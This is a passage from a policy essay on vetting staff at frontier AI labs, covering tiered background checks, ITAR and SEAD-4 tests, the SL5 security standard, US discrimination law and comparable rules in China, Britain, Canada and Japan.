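2. Record each person's legal status and, for foreign persons, the country that counts under the deemed export rule.
3. Compare the two lists to find out who needs a licence for what.
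4. Put up barriers, such as locked rooms and separate accounts, between people and the material they may not see.
5. Screen the people who will get access, including contractors and temporary staff.
6. Train everyone. Tennessee Tech's *Technology Control Plan Template* has separate entries for foreign staff, who need to know the limits of their access, and for American staff who work with controlled technology.
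7. Audit the plan and revise it when people, buildings or projects change. Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* tells researchers to consult the university's research security office before making such changes.

An AI lab cannot classify in advance what its internal models will write. Access logs in other industries record who opened stored files, but Just Security proposes that AI labs instead log what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. These logs would deter misuse and let a lab determine later what someone had received. They would also put the lab's most sensitive questions and answers in one place, so the lab would need to guard the logs as carefully as the models.

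### Three tiers and three jobs

Just Security's proposal matches the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. The table shows how this would work for three jobs at an imaginary lab.

| Job | Most sensitive access | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Payments engineer | Billing software and released models | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Biological-risk evaluator | Unreleased models with weakened safeguards | The same, plus a review of foreign contacts |
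| Inference engineer | Servers that hold the model weights | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, finances and continuing checks |

The payments engineer is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. In a few minutes, the lab confirms his work permit and checks that neither he nor any organisation he still works for is on a list such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. It does not ask where his parents live, because he has no access to anything that would make them worth threatening. This would change if his job gave him access to customers' records. Ahmad Abouammo was useful to Saudi Arabia because he could look up private data about Twitter's users, so the lab has to base its checks on what a person can access, not on their job title.

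The biological-risk evaluator tests whether a new model would help somebody make a pathogen. She is Chinese too, and the lab asks about her travel, foreign income, other posts, and regular contacts in countries that spy on American companies. If she visits her parents in Wuhan every year, the lab should discuss it with her rather than refuse her access, but a second salary from a Chinese military university would probably end her access. Even if she passes the vetting, the lab may still need an export licence for some of her tests.

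The inference engineer runs the servers that answer customers' questions, so he could copy the model's weights. He is Canadian and has no troubling contacts, but he has $200,000 in gambling debts. A rule against Chinese nationals would not cover him. The lab might move him to other work until he has a repayment plan, or let him access the weights only with a colleague present.

These tiers protect weights better than they protect training methods. A senior researcher who designs the methods may never handle the weights, so she would get the middle level of review. A lab more worried about its methods than its weights should put the people who know most of those methods in the top tier.

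### Two government tests that labs could borrow

Section 126.18 of the arms regulations (ITAR) contains a test of foreign contacts. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced it for foreign companies that receive American defence technology and employ people from other countries. Some allies had objected to collecting details of their workers' birthplaces and citizenships. An American lab can borrow only the method, because the section gives it no permission to share anything with its own staff.

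The current text, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, lets a company rely on a clearance from its own government or screen employees itself and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The screening looks for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. These include:

- regular travel there, or a home there
- recent or continuing contact with the country's agents, brokers or nationals
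- business relationships with people from the country
- a salary or other continuing payments from it
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it

The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

Nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access" under this section. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, the company must presume that he is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Read literally, this includes phone calls to family, so almost every Chinese engineer would start with a presumption against him. The country list is also wrong for an AI lab. It leaves out Saudi Arabia, whose officials allegedly had dealings with the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI. A lab would do better to ask everybody the same questions about every country,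 and to give most weight to money, official posts and contact with officials.

The other test is the one the government uses for security clearances. It appears in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy as Security Executive Agent. Its thirteen guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drugs, crime and misuse of computers. The deciding official must weigh the whole person, including how serious and how recent any misconduct was, whether it was voluntary and whether it exposes the person to pressure.

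Each SEAD-4 guideline lists what should cause concern and what may ease it. A relative abroad is a concern if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. The concern is smaller if the relative's job and country make a conflict of loyalties unlikely, if the person being vetted has deep and long-standing ties in America, or if they promptly report approaches from foreigners. Debt and unexplained wealth count against a person, but debt from an illness or a divorce counts for less if the person has acted responsibly. SEAD-4 also forbids discrimination by national origin.

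Just Security recommends that labs adapt these guidelines for their most sensitive roles. Labs would have to change them a lot, because the government wrote them to choose among people who are nearly all American citizens. SEAD-4 requires people to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", and a patriotic French citizen would fail that standard without being a danger to anyone. The guideline on foreign preference counts against people who apply for another citizenship or do not use an American passport at the border, which makes no sense for someone who has never had an American passport. Federal disability law also limits what an employer may ask about health, and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.

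SEAD-4 requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and this is the most important rule for a lab to change. There is nearly always some doubt about an engineer with parents in Beijing, so a lab that copied the rule would exclude most Chinese nationals one at a time. A better rule would have the lab respond to doubt by narrowing a person's access, and end it only if no narrower access would be safe.

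### The SL5 standard

The fullest scheme written for AI labs is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group named after the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels. It draws on advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who wrote it, want labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and their main example is a lab close to automating its own research.

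The lab gives every job one of five "sensitivity levels". Staff at all five fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances. The lab checks their answers against sources that private companies may lawfully use. At the top two levels, investigators also interview employees and their references. The lab screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

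Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also tell the lab about their travel, and those at the fifth must also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Any operation on the weights requires two authorised people, at least one of them from the fifth level. Only fifth-level employees may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and they may not be there alone.

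A payments engineer would hardly notice the check proposed in Just Security, but Thiergart and colleagues would have him fill in a form like an intelligence officer's. That is too much for a lab that sells chatbots. It is easier to defend at a lab whose models do most of its research, because a foreign intelligence service might spend years getting one person inside.

None of the five levels depends on nationality, but the draft leaves open how to screen foreign nationals, and staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard. The problem is as much practical as legal. An investigator can look up court records and call a former manager in Ohio, but in Harbin the records may be closed to her and the manager may be afraid to speak. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited", and think labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to make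 it good enough against the strongest states.

### What the government could add

The government knows things no private investigator can find out, such as whether an engineer's university friend works for a foreign intelligence service. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies may help willing companies, but sets out no procedure for it. The clause does not mention the FBI, which would probably hold much of the relevant information from its counterintelligence investigations.

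Just Security suggests that the government keep the intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation. In practice, the lab might send an agency the names of the few people who can move model weights, with their consent. The agency would check the names against its files and reply that it had no concerns, advised limits on access, or advised against access. The lab would then decide what access to give. Alternatively, the agency could show the intelligence to one or two of the lab's security officers who hold clearances. This would let the lab judge the evidence, but more people would know the secret.

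An employee who lost access this way would have little to appeal against. Under a 1995 executive order, people refused a clearance get written reasons (as detailed as national security permits), a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel. Judges rarely second-guess the result, but the person at least learns that there was a decision. These rights do not apply to a recommendation to a lab, because it is not a clearance decision, and the White House text states that the memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government. The employee could challenge only the lab, which might not know the reason itself.

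The government could fix much of this without a new law. It could give the employee an unclassified summary whenever possible, and have a second official review the file without seeing the first official's recommendation. Mistakes are likely enough to justify these steps. Thousands of people can share the same Chinese name when it is spelled in English, so an analyst may record one person's employer in another person's file.

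### What discrimination law forbids

Two federal laws matter most when a lab makes its own decision.

| | Civil Rights Act of 1964, Title VII | Immigration and Nationality Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids discrimination by | National origin | Citizenship status |
| In | Hiring, firing, pay, assignments | Hiring and firing |
| Protects | Everyone working in the US, including visa holders | Citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green card holders |
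| Main security exception | The person fails a security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination |

National origin means roughly the country a person or their ancestors came from, while citizenship is a legal status that can change. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII does not bar employers from hiring only American citizens. It added that an employer may not choose among foreigners by origin, for example by hiring those of English descent and rejecting Mexicans.

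Both exceptions apply only when the government has imposed a requirement, so an employer's own worries about spying are not enough. A recommendation under NSPM-11 would not seem to count as a requirement, because the company remains free to ignore it. A lab that followed the recommendation could therefore face a discrimination claim without being able to show the court the evidence behind its decision, or even see that evidence itself.

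Export rules give employers less reason to turn away foreign applicants than many companies assume. The Justice Department took the position in 2023 that the rules "impose no such hiring restrictions", meaning they do not stop companies from hiring refugees and people granted asylum, who need no licence to see controlled technology. The ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect an engineer who needs a work visa, and a company may refuse to hire anyone who needs one. But if it refuses only the Chinese applicants who need visas, it risks violating Title VII.

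### The case against SpaceX

In August 2023 the department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 it had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and had refused to hire them because of their status. For two of those years, according to the department, SpaceX hired only citizens and green card holders. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

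SpaceX denied wrongdoing and argued that export laws impose "strict limitations on who it can employ", according to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk’s SpaceX*. Musk complained that the company could not even hire Canadians. This was a fair criticism of the arms regulations, under which most Canadians without green cards would need some form of authorisation to see rocket designs, but the suit concerned people who did not need authorisation.

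No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. A federal court in Texas had stopped the proceedings because SpaceX challenged the constitutional status of the administrative judges who would hear the case, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025). In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office with Musk as a close ally, the Justice Department moved to drop the case. It asked for dismissal with prejudice, which would prevent it from bringing the same case again, according to JURIST's *US DOJ seeks to drop lawsuit accusing SpaceX of immigrant discrimination* (2025).

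Dropping the suit did not change the statute. Rejected applicants can still file charges, and a later administration could sue another company. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* names General Motors as another company that broke discrimination law by applying export rules too broadly. A lab drawing up a control plan should therefore ask about citizenship after it has decided whether to hire someone, and use the answer to decide what that person may see.

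### California's law on background reports

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports that an employer buys from outside investigators. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report.

This is awkward for a lab that suspects someone. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". An agent who read the assessment would learn what had given him away, but an innocent engineer who cannot read it cannot point out that it describes someone else with the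 same name.

Labs can limit the problem by using investigators on their own payroll, who face fewer duties because the act is mainly about outside firms. This may be one more reason for the recent hiring of former counterintelligence officers. A recommendation from a government agency would probably fall outside the act too. Just Security proposes that Congress override California's procedure for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs while keeping the protections for everyone else. That is a reasonable compromise if the override comes with another way to correct mistakes, such as a review by someone who can see the full report. Without one, the people whom a mistake would harm most would lose the safeguard.

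State law also affects monitoring after hiring. Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy rules and an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, among their unsolved problems.

### A lab that moves all its Chinese nationals off one project

Suppose a San Francisco lab is training its most capable model yet. Twelve of the eighty people on the project are Chinese citizens, nine on work visas and three with green cards. After reading about a spy case at another company, the chief executive moves all twelve to other teams at the same pay. A French engineer and an American born in Shanghai stay. No contract or licence rule requires the move.

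The ban on citizenship discrimination does not apply to this decision, because it covers hiring and firing but not transfers. Title VII does cover transfers. The lab would argue that it went by current passports, not origin, and point to the engineer from Shanghai who kept her place. That is a serious argument, since Title VII allows distinctions by citizenship. But the lab singled out foreigners from one country, rather than all non-citizens, and left the French engineer alone. That looks much more like the conduct the Supreme Court warned about in *Espinoza*.

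Keeping their pay the same would not protect the lab. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer has to show only some harm to the terms of the job, not significant harm. Losing a place on the company's most important project should be enough. The twelve might also sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which forbids racial discrimination in contracts and which some courts also apply to discrimination against foreigners. The lab would probably lose, though no court appears to have ruled on a case quite like this one at an AI company.

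The answer changes if the government intervenes. If BIS sent the lab an is-informed letter requiring a licence to release the model's weights to Chinese foreign persons, the lab would have to keep the nine engineers on visas away from the weights until it had licences for them. It would have no such reason to move the three with green cards, because export law treats them like Americans. If the project became classified, the lab would need clearances for everyone on it. It could then remove all twelve, but it would also have to remove the French engineer.

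The lab could instead have vetted all eighty people by the same standard. Suppose it found that two of the Chinese engineers had undeclared income from Chinese companies, and that an American on the project had a paid post at a university in Shenzhen. It would move those three and leave the other ten Chinese engineers where they were. Any of the three could still sue, and the lab would have to show that it had treated people with similar records alike. But it would be in a far stronger position, because it could give a reason for each decision unrelated to where the person came from. It would also have found the American, whom the chief executive's order would have left on the project.

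### Objections to vetting

Even an accurate check will flag mostly innocent people when spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and runs a check that catches both but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags about 42 people, and 40 of them are innocent. The Pentagon has had trouble vetting the academics it funds, which it does on a larger scale. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that the department's inspector general found two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. The Pentagon now plans to use software for the screening, and some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative.

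Tiers reduce the number of false alarms. If only 100 people can move the weights, the same check on them wrongly flags about two, and investigators have time to look at both properly. It also helps if a flag leads to a second look instead of a refusal. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that automated tools are for "decision support" and that human analysts should judge context and intent. The Pentagon's rules for academics follow this approach in one respect, since writing a paper with a colleague in China is not enough by itself to lose funding. False alarms still do harm, because an engineer who is wrongly flagged could spend three months under review while her colleagues finish the project.

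Critics may also call this vetting a form of profiling. If the lab asks about family, friends and travel in China, Chinese employees will fail more often than others, so the lab is in effect excluding people by nationality. Title VII partly addresses this by making a neutral rule that falls more heavily on people of one national origin unlawful unless the employer can show that the job requires it. In 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

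The objection is right about a lab that counts every phone call home against an employee, or that settles every doubt against them. It is weaker against a test that looks at money, concealed posts and dealings with officials, which most Chinese engineers would pass and some Americans would fail. A lab can find out which kind of test it has by comparing refusal rates by nationality. If it refuses nearly all of its Chinese applicants for the top tier and hardly anyone else, it should have to explain why, because a careful review of individuals would rarely divide them so sharply by nationality.

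Coercion is the hardest problem, and the senators who distrust vetting are right that vetting alone cannot solve it. Someone whose parents are in danger has a strong reason to lie on a questionnaire. Continuing checks may pick up sudden travel or unexplained money, but they are more likely to miss a threat than a bribe because threats leave fewer traces.

The best response to coercion is to make it less useful and easier to report. Under the SL5 draft, a threatened engineer could not export the model weights without a second person's approval. The systems holding the weights would also have a physical cap on how fast data can leave, so copying a whole model would take too long even if the other defences failed. Neither measure would stop the engineer from passing on ideas in conversation.

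Whether employees report threats from abroad depends on what happens to those who do. SEAD-4 counts prompt reporting of such a threat in a person's favour, and labs should adopt at least that provision. An engineer will keep quiet about a call from the police in his home town if he expects to lose his job, and with it his visa, the day he tells the security team. He is more likely to report the call if the lab has promised in writing to move him to less sensitive work on full pay and help him contact the FBI.

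## China, Britain and other governments

The American debate is mostly about whether to let foreigners into AI labs. China worries more about its own experts leaving. Britain screens many foreign researchers at universities but not at AI companies. Canada and Japan have rules based on whom a researcher works for rather than their nationality.

### Party branches, state shares and police posts in China

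Most of China's leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, are private companies, but the Communist Party has several ways to establish a presence in them. The party's constitution requires a branch in any workplace with three or more full party members, and company law requires firms to let the branch operate. In a private firm, the branch consists of employees who promote party policy but have no legal power to overrule managers. Like an embedded officer, they also answer to a chain of command outside the firm, in their case a higher party committee, but they see only what their jobs allow. Outsiders do not know how much they report about research.

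The state also buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. An ordinary investor with 1% would have almost no influence. The usual explanation for these "golden shares" is that the state wants to control what the platforms publish, though a director can also ask about research.

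China has come closest to embedding officers in private companies. In 2015 its Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, announced that it would open offices inside major internet companies. Their stated purpose was to fight online fraud and other crime, not to guard research. Since August 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The United States has no compulsory review before release. The Chinese assessment is largely about forbidden content, so officials learn little from it about how well a company protects its model weights.

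### Keeping experts in

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be arrested. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad.

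These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but the government has since published a legal basis for such limits. Rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens officials consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Officials plan to expand the list of people affected, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays the report. They had grown more anxious after the American company Meta bought the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

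The limits require permits for travel but do not ban it completely. According to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies, and it is unclear whether the new family rule covers everyone on the list.

Exit controls and bans on foreign researchers protect against different losses. China restricts engineers' travel because of what they know, even if nobody doubts their loyalty. The restrictions make it harder for foreign companies to hire them and for foreign intelligence services to approach them at conferences, but do not stop them from sending files abroad from their desks in Hangzhou. The family rule gives those who do travel a strong reason to return, because their children cannot leave China without permission. American senators fear that Beijing uses relatives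 in much the same way to put pressure on Chinese employees of American labs.

The policy could also lead China to lose talent. Bloomberg expects it to push ambitious researchers to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Chinese researchers already abroad may hesitate to return if they might not be allowed to leave again. American labs would benefit, but only if the United States still let them hire these researchers.

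China has done much less to keep foreigners out. Few work at its leading labs, and in October 2025 it introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers who have no job offer yet. But its 2020 Export Control Law is somewhat like the deemed export rule, in that a Chinese company or citizen may need a licence to give controlled technology to a foreign individual.

### The draft controls of October 2026

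On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 would be banned and 26 restricted. Companies could still export the restricted technologies if they follow the rules. The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, central government work or critical information systems.

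China's draft export controls apply to technology regardless of who receives it. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the official description of the draft as routine management not directed at any specific country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places it in the context of competition with Washington. Still, nothing reported about the draft would require a company to sort its staff by citizenship.

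China also took a clear position on whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, which the American order of June 2026 left open. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but using it through a website, app or programming interface would not, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suits companies that want foreign customers, and it leaves those customers free to attempt distillation.

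EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a separate rule requiring advance registration of technology exports took effect on the day of the proposal. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. So far, China has restricted AI engineers' personal travel more tightly than the release of their models.

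### Britain's check on foreign researchers

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) began in 2007 as a check on foreign postgraduate students, and the government extended it to researchers in 2021. It is meant to stop people from learning things in Britain that would help a foreign state build advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction, not to protect companies' trade secrets.

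Whether someone needs an ATAS certificate depends on their nationality and their field. The UK Government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union, but not China, India or Israel. The list of fields for research degrees and research jobs includes artificial intelligence, computer science and mathematics, but the much shorter list for taught master's degrees leaves them out. An Indian student can therefore take a taught master's in AI without a certificate but will need one to stay on for a doctorate.

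The application is free, and applicants list their education, jobs, publications, funding and two referees. Officials check the answers against academic and official records. According to the UK Government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, someone with two nationalities doesn't need the check if one of them is exempt and they use that passport. People with permanent residence are also exempt. The American arms rules, by contrast, count every citizenship a person has ever held.

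The job rules apply only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students, which universities have and ordinary companies generally do not. The list of job types also leaves out software developers. A Chinese researcher would probably not need a certificate to join Google DeepMind, which has more valuable secrets, but would need one for a doctorate in AI at Imperial College London.

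Britain publishes figures on ATAS refusals, which makes the scheme easier to judge than most such systems. The table's data come from the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| ATAS decisions in 2025 | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

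More than 95% of applicants from countries that Britain does not exempt passed the check. A ban on those nationalities would have excluded about 21 applicants who passed for every one officials turned down. But the figures do not show how many of the 1,343 people turned down would have done any harm, how many worked on AI, or how many risky applicants passed. They also leave out anyone the scheme deterred from applying.

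The government also does not publish refusals by country. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a minister said that the scheme is "country-agnostic". That may be true of how officials judge applications, but it is hard to reconcile with the list of 38 exempt countries, since a person's country determines whether they have to apply. Without a breakdown by country, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese applicants fare worse than Indian applicants with similar records.

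The usual complaint about Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is delay. In 2023 the Russell Group, which represents leading British universities, warned that slow checks were causing researchers to pull out of projects and businesses to withdraw money (*ATAS vetting scheme delays deterring talent and putting research projects at risk*, 2023). Average processing times have since improved. Of 33,945 applications up to mid-November 2025, only 670 took longer than the target of 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, 2025).

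Delays to the slow 2% of applications can still do a lot of harm. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the MP Wendy Chamberlain described waits of up to six months at the University of St Andrews. She also described a Syrian academic there who was going through a routine renewal when his father died. Officials told him he would have to start both applications again if he went home for the funeral. When her staff rang the Foreign Office, which runs the scheme, the person who answered had not heard of it. The minister replied that sensitive knowledge "cannot be recovered" once someone has shared it, and that applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to 35,000. A frontier lab that had to clear every new foreign employee this way would need to plan for occasional waits of half a year.

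### Britain's access to the models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government, much as CAISI does in the United States. It can look at a model before release only if the company agrees. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026.

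The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Ticong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times, that the decision worried officials. Anthropic has not explained it publicly. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions a suspicion that the company was falling into line with the Trump administration, but no published evidence confirms this. The British government pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

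Britain has little leverage over an American lab that refuses to cooperate. The European Union has more, because its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models under the AI Act. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American executive order, but adds that labs are reluctant to be open with the AI Office because it is a regulator. As far as the public record shows, neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the AI Office stations anyone permanently inside a lab.

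Since 2023, obtaining or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power has been a crime in Britain, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The law applies to British citizens as well as foreigners.

### Ties instead of passports

In 2024, Canada stopped awarding federal grants to projects that aim to advance sensitive technologies, including AI, if anyone on the team currently works for or receives money from one of about a hundred listed institutions. The government chose institutions linked to foreign militaries or security services, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. The rule applies to researchers of any nationality, so a Chinese citizen without such ties is still eligible. Researchers who have ended their ties can also apply. The policy covers public research money, so it does not stop a private lab from hiring anybody.

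Japan's rule does reach companies. Japanese law requires a licence to give controlled technology to a non-resident, but a foreigner becomes a resident on taking a job at an office in Japan, or after six months in the country. This used to mean that a company could share the technology freely with someone who was still working for a foreign government. Since May 2022 the company has needed a licence if the resident falls into one of three groups:

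- people employed by a foreign government or organisation and bound to follow its instructions
- people who get a large financial benefit from a foreign government, such as a quarter or more of their income
- people acting in Japan on a foreign government's instructions

Japanese citizens can fall into any of these groups. The rule is a better guide than citizenship to which employees are dangerous, but the employer largely relies on what people declare about themselves. It can therefore miss a secret agent, who will lie, and an engineer whose parents are under threat in Shanghai, who may have no ties that the rule covers.

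In 2008 the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear courses and sites, citing a United Nations resolution. Iranian-born residents sued, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the finding that the ban was unlawful discrimination. In 2025 the government published a draft law that would base screening on research field instead of nationality. It would screen researchers and master's students before they work with sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes.

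Four hypothetical researchers show how much the choice of trigger matters. Each is either a citizen of the country concerned or has no permanent residence there. All want to do AI research that the country considers sensitive, and in Japan's case the technology requires a licence for transfer to China.

| Researcher | Britain: university post | Canada: federal grant | Japan: controlled technology | US lab, if it barred all foreign nationals |
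|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with parents in Shanghai and no other ties | Checked | Eligible | No licence needed | Barred |
| British citizen with a paid post at a listed Chinese military university | Not checked | Ineligible | Licence needed | Barred |
| American citizen with the same post | Not checked | Ineligible | Licence needed | Admitted |
| Canadian citizen who has kept an Iranian passport | Not checked | Eligible | No licence needed | Barred |

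ATAS misses both people on a Chinese military university's payroll. The Canadian and Japanese rules catch both, but neither addresses the pressure Beijing could put on the first researcher's parents. The American ban would exclude three of the four researchers but admit one of the two with the most worrying connection.

### British and Canadian researchers under an American ban

A rule against all foreign nationals would treat Canadians and Russians alike. If it followed the June letter, which covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, it would also apply outside the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is British. Under such a rule, Google would need an exemption or a licence before he could use the company's best models.

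The United States shares weapons technology with some allies under looser rules. Under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, approved British organisations can receive many American military items and designs without a licence. According to the UK Government's *AUKUS*, some sensitive technology stays outside the exemption. Canada has had its own exemption for much longer. These arrangements would not automatically help a British engineer working in San Francisco, but they show that Washington can write separate rules for allies. It did so for AI in January 2025, when the short-lived control on model weights exempted employees of companies based in 18 partner countries.

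America has reason to vet researchers from allied countries rather than bar them. The best argument for barring them is that an allied passport proves little, as the case of Klaus Fuchs showed, but America now has far better ways to check such a person. Private background checks are much easier in London or Toronto than in China, and British and Canadian intelligence services already share secrets with their American counterparts.

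A blanket ban would also shut out people whose help the United States may want. In April, AISI found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If a ban on all foreign nationals were applied literally, AISI's British testers would need an exemption to repeat that work on the next model. RUSI argues that the June order has already strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty" among governments whose citizens lost access overnight. A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, has announced plans for a British frontier model.

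Exempting allies would solve most of these problems but would leave out India, which is on neither Britain's list of 38 countries nor the American list of 18 partners. India is among the largest sources of AI researchers in the United States, and it is not the country that worries the senators and intelligence officials. Indian engineers would lose access mainly because their government is not a close enough ally.
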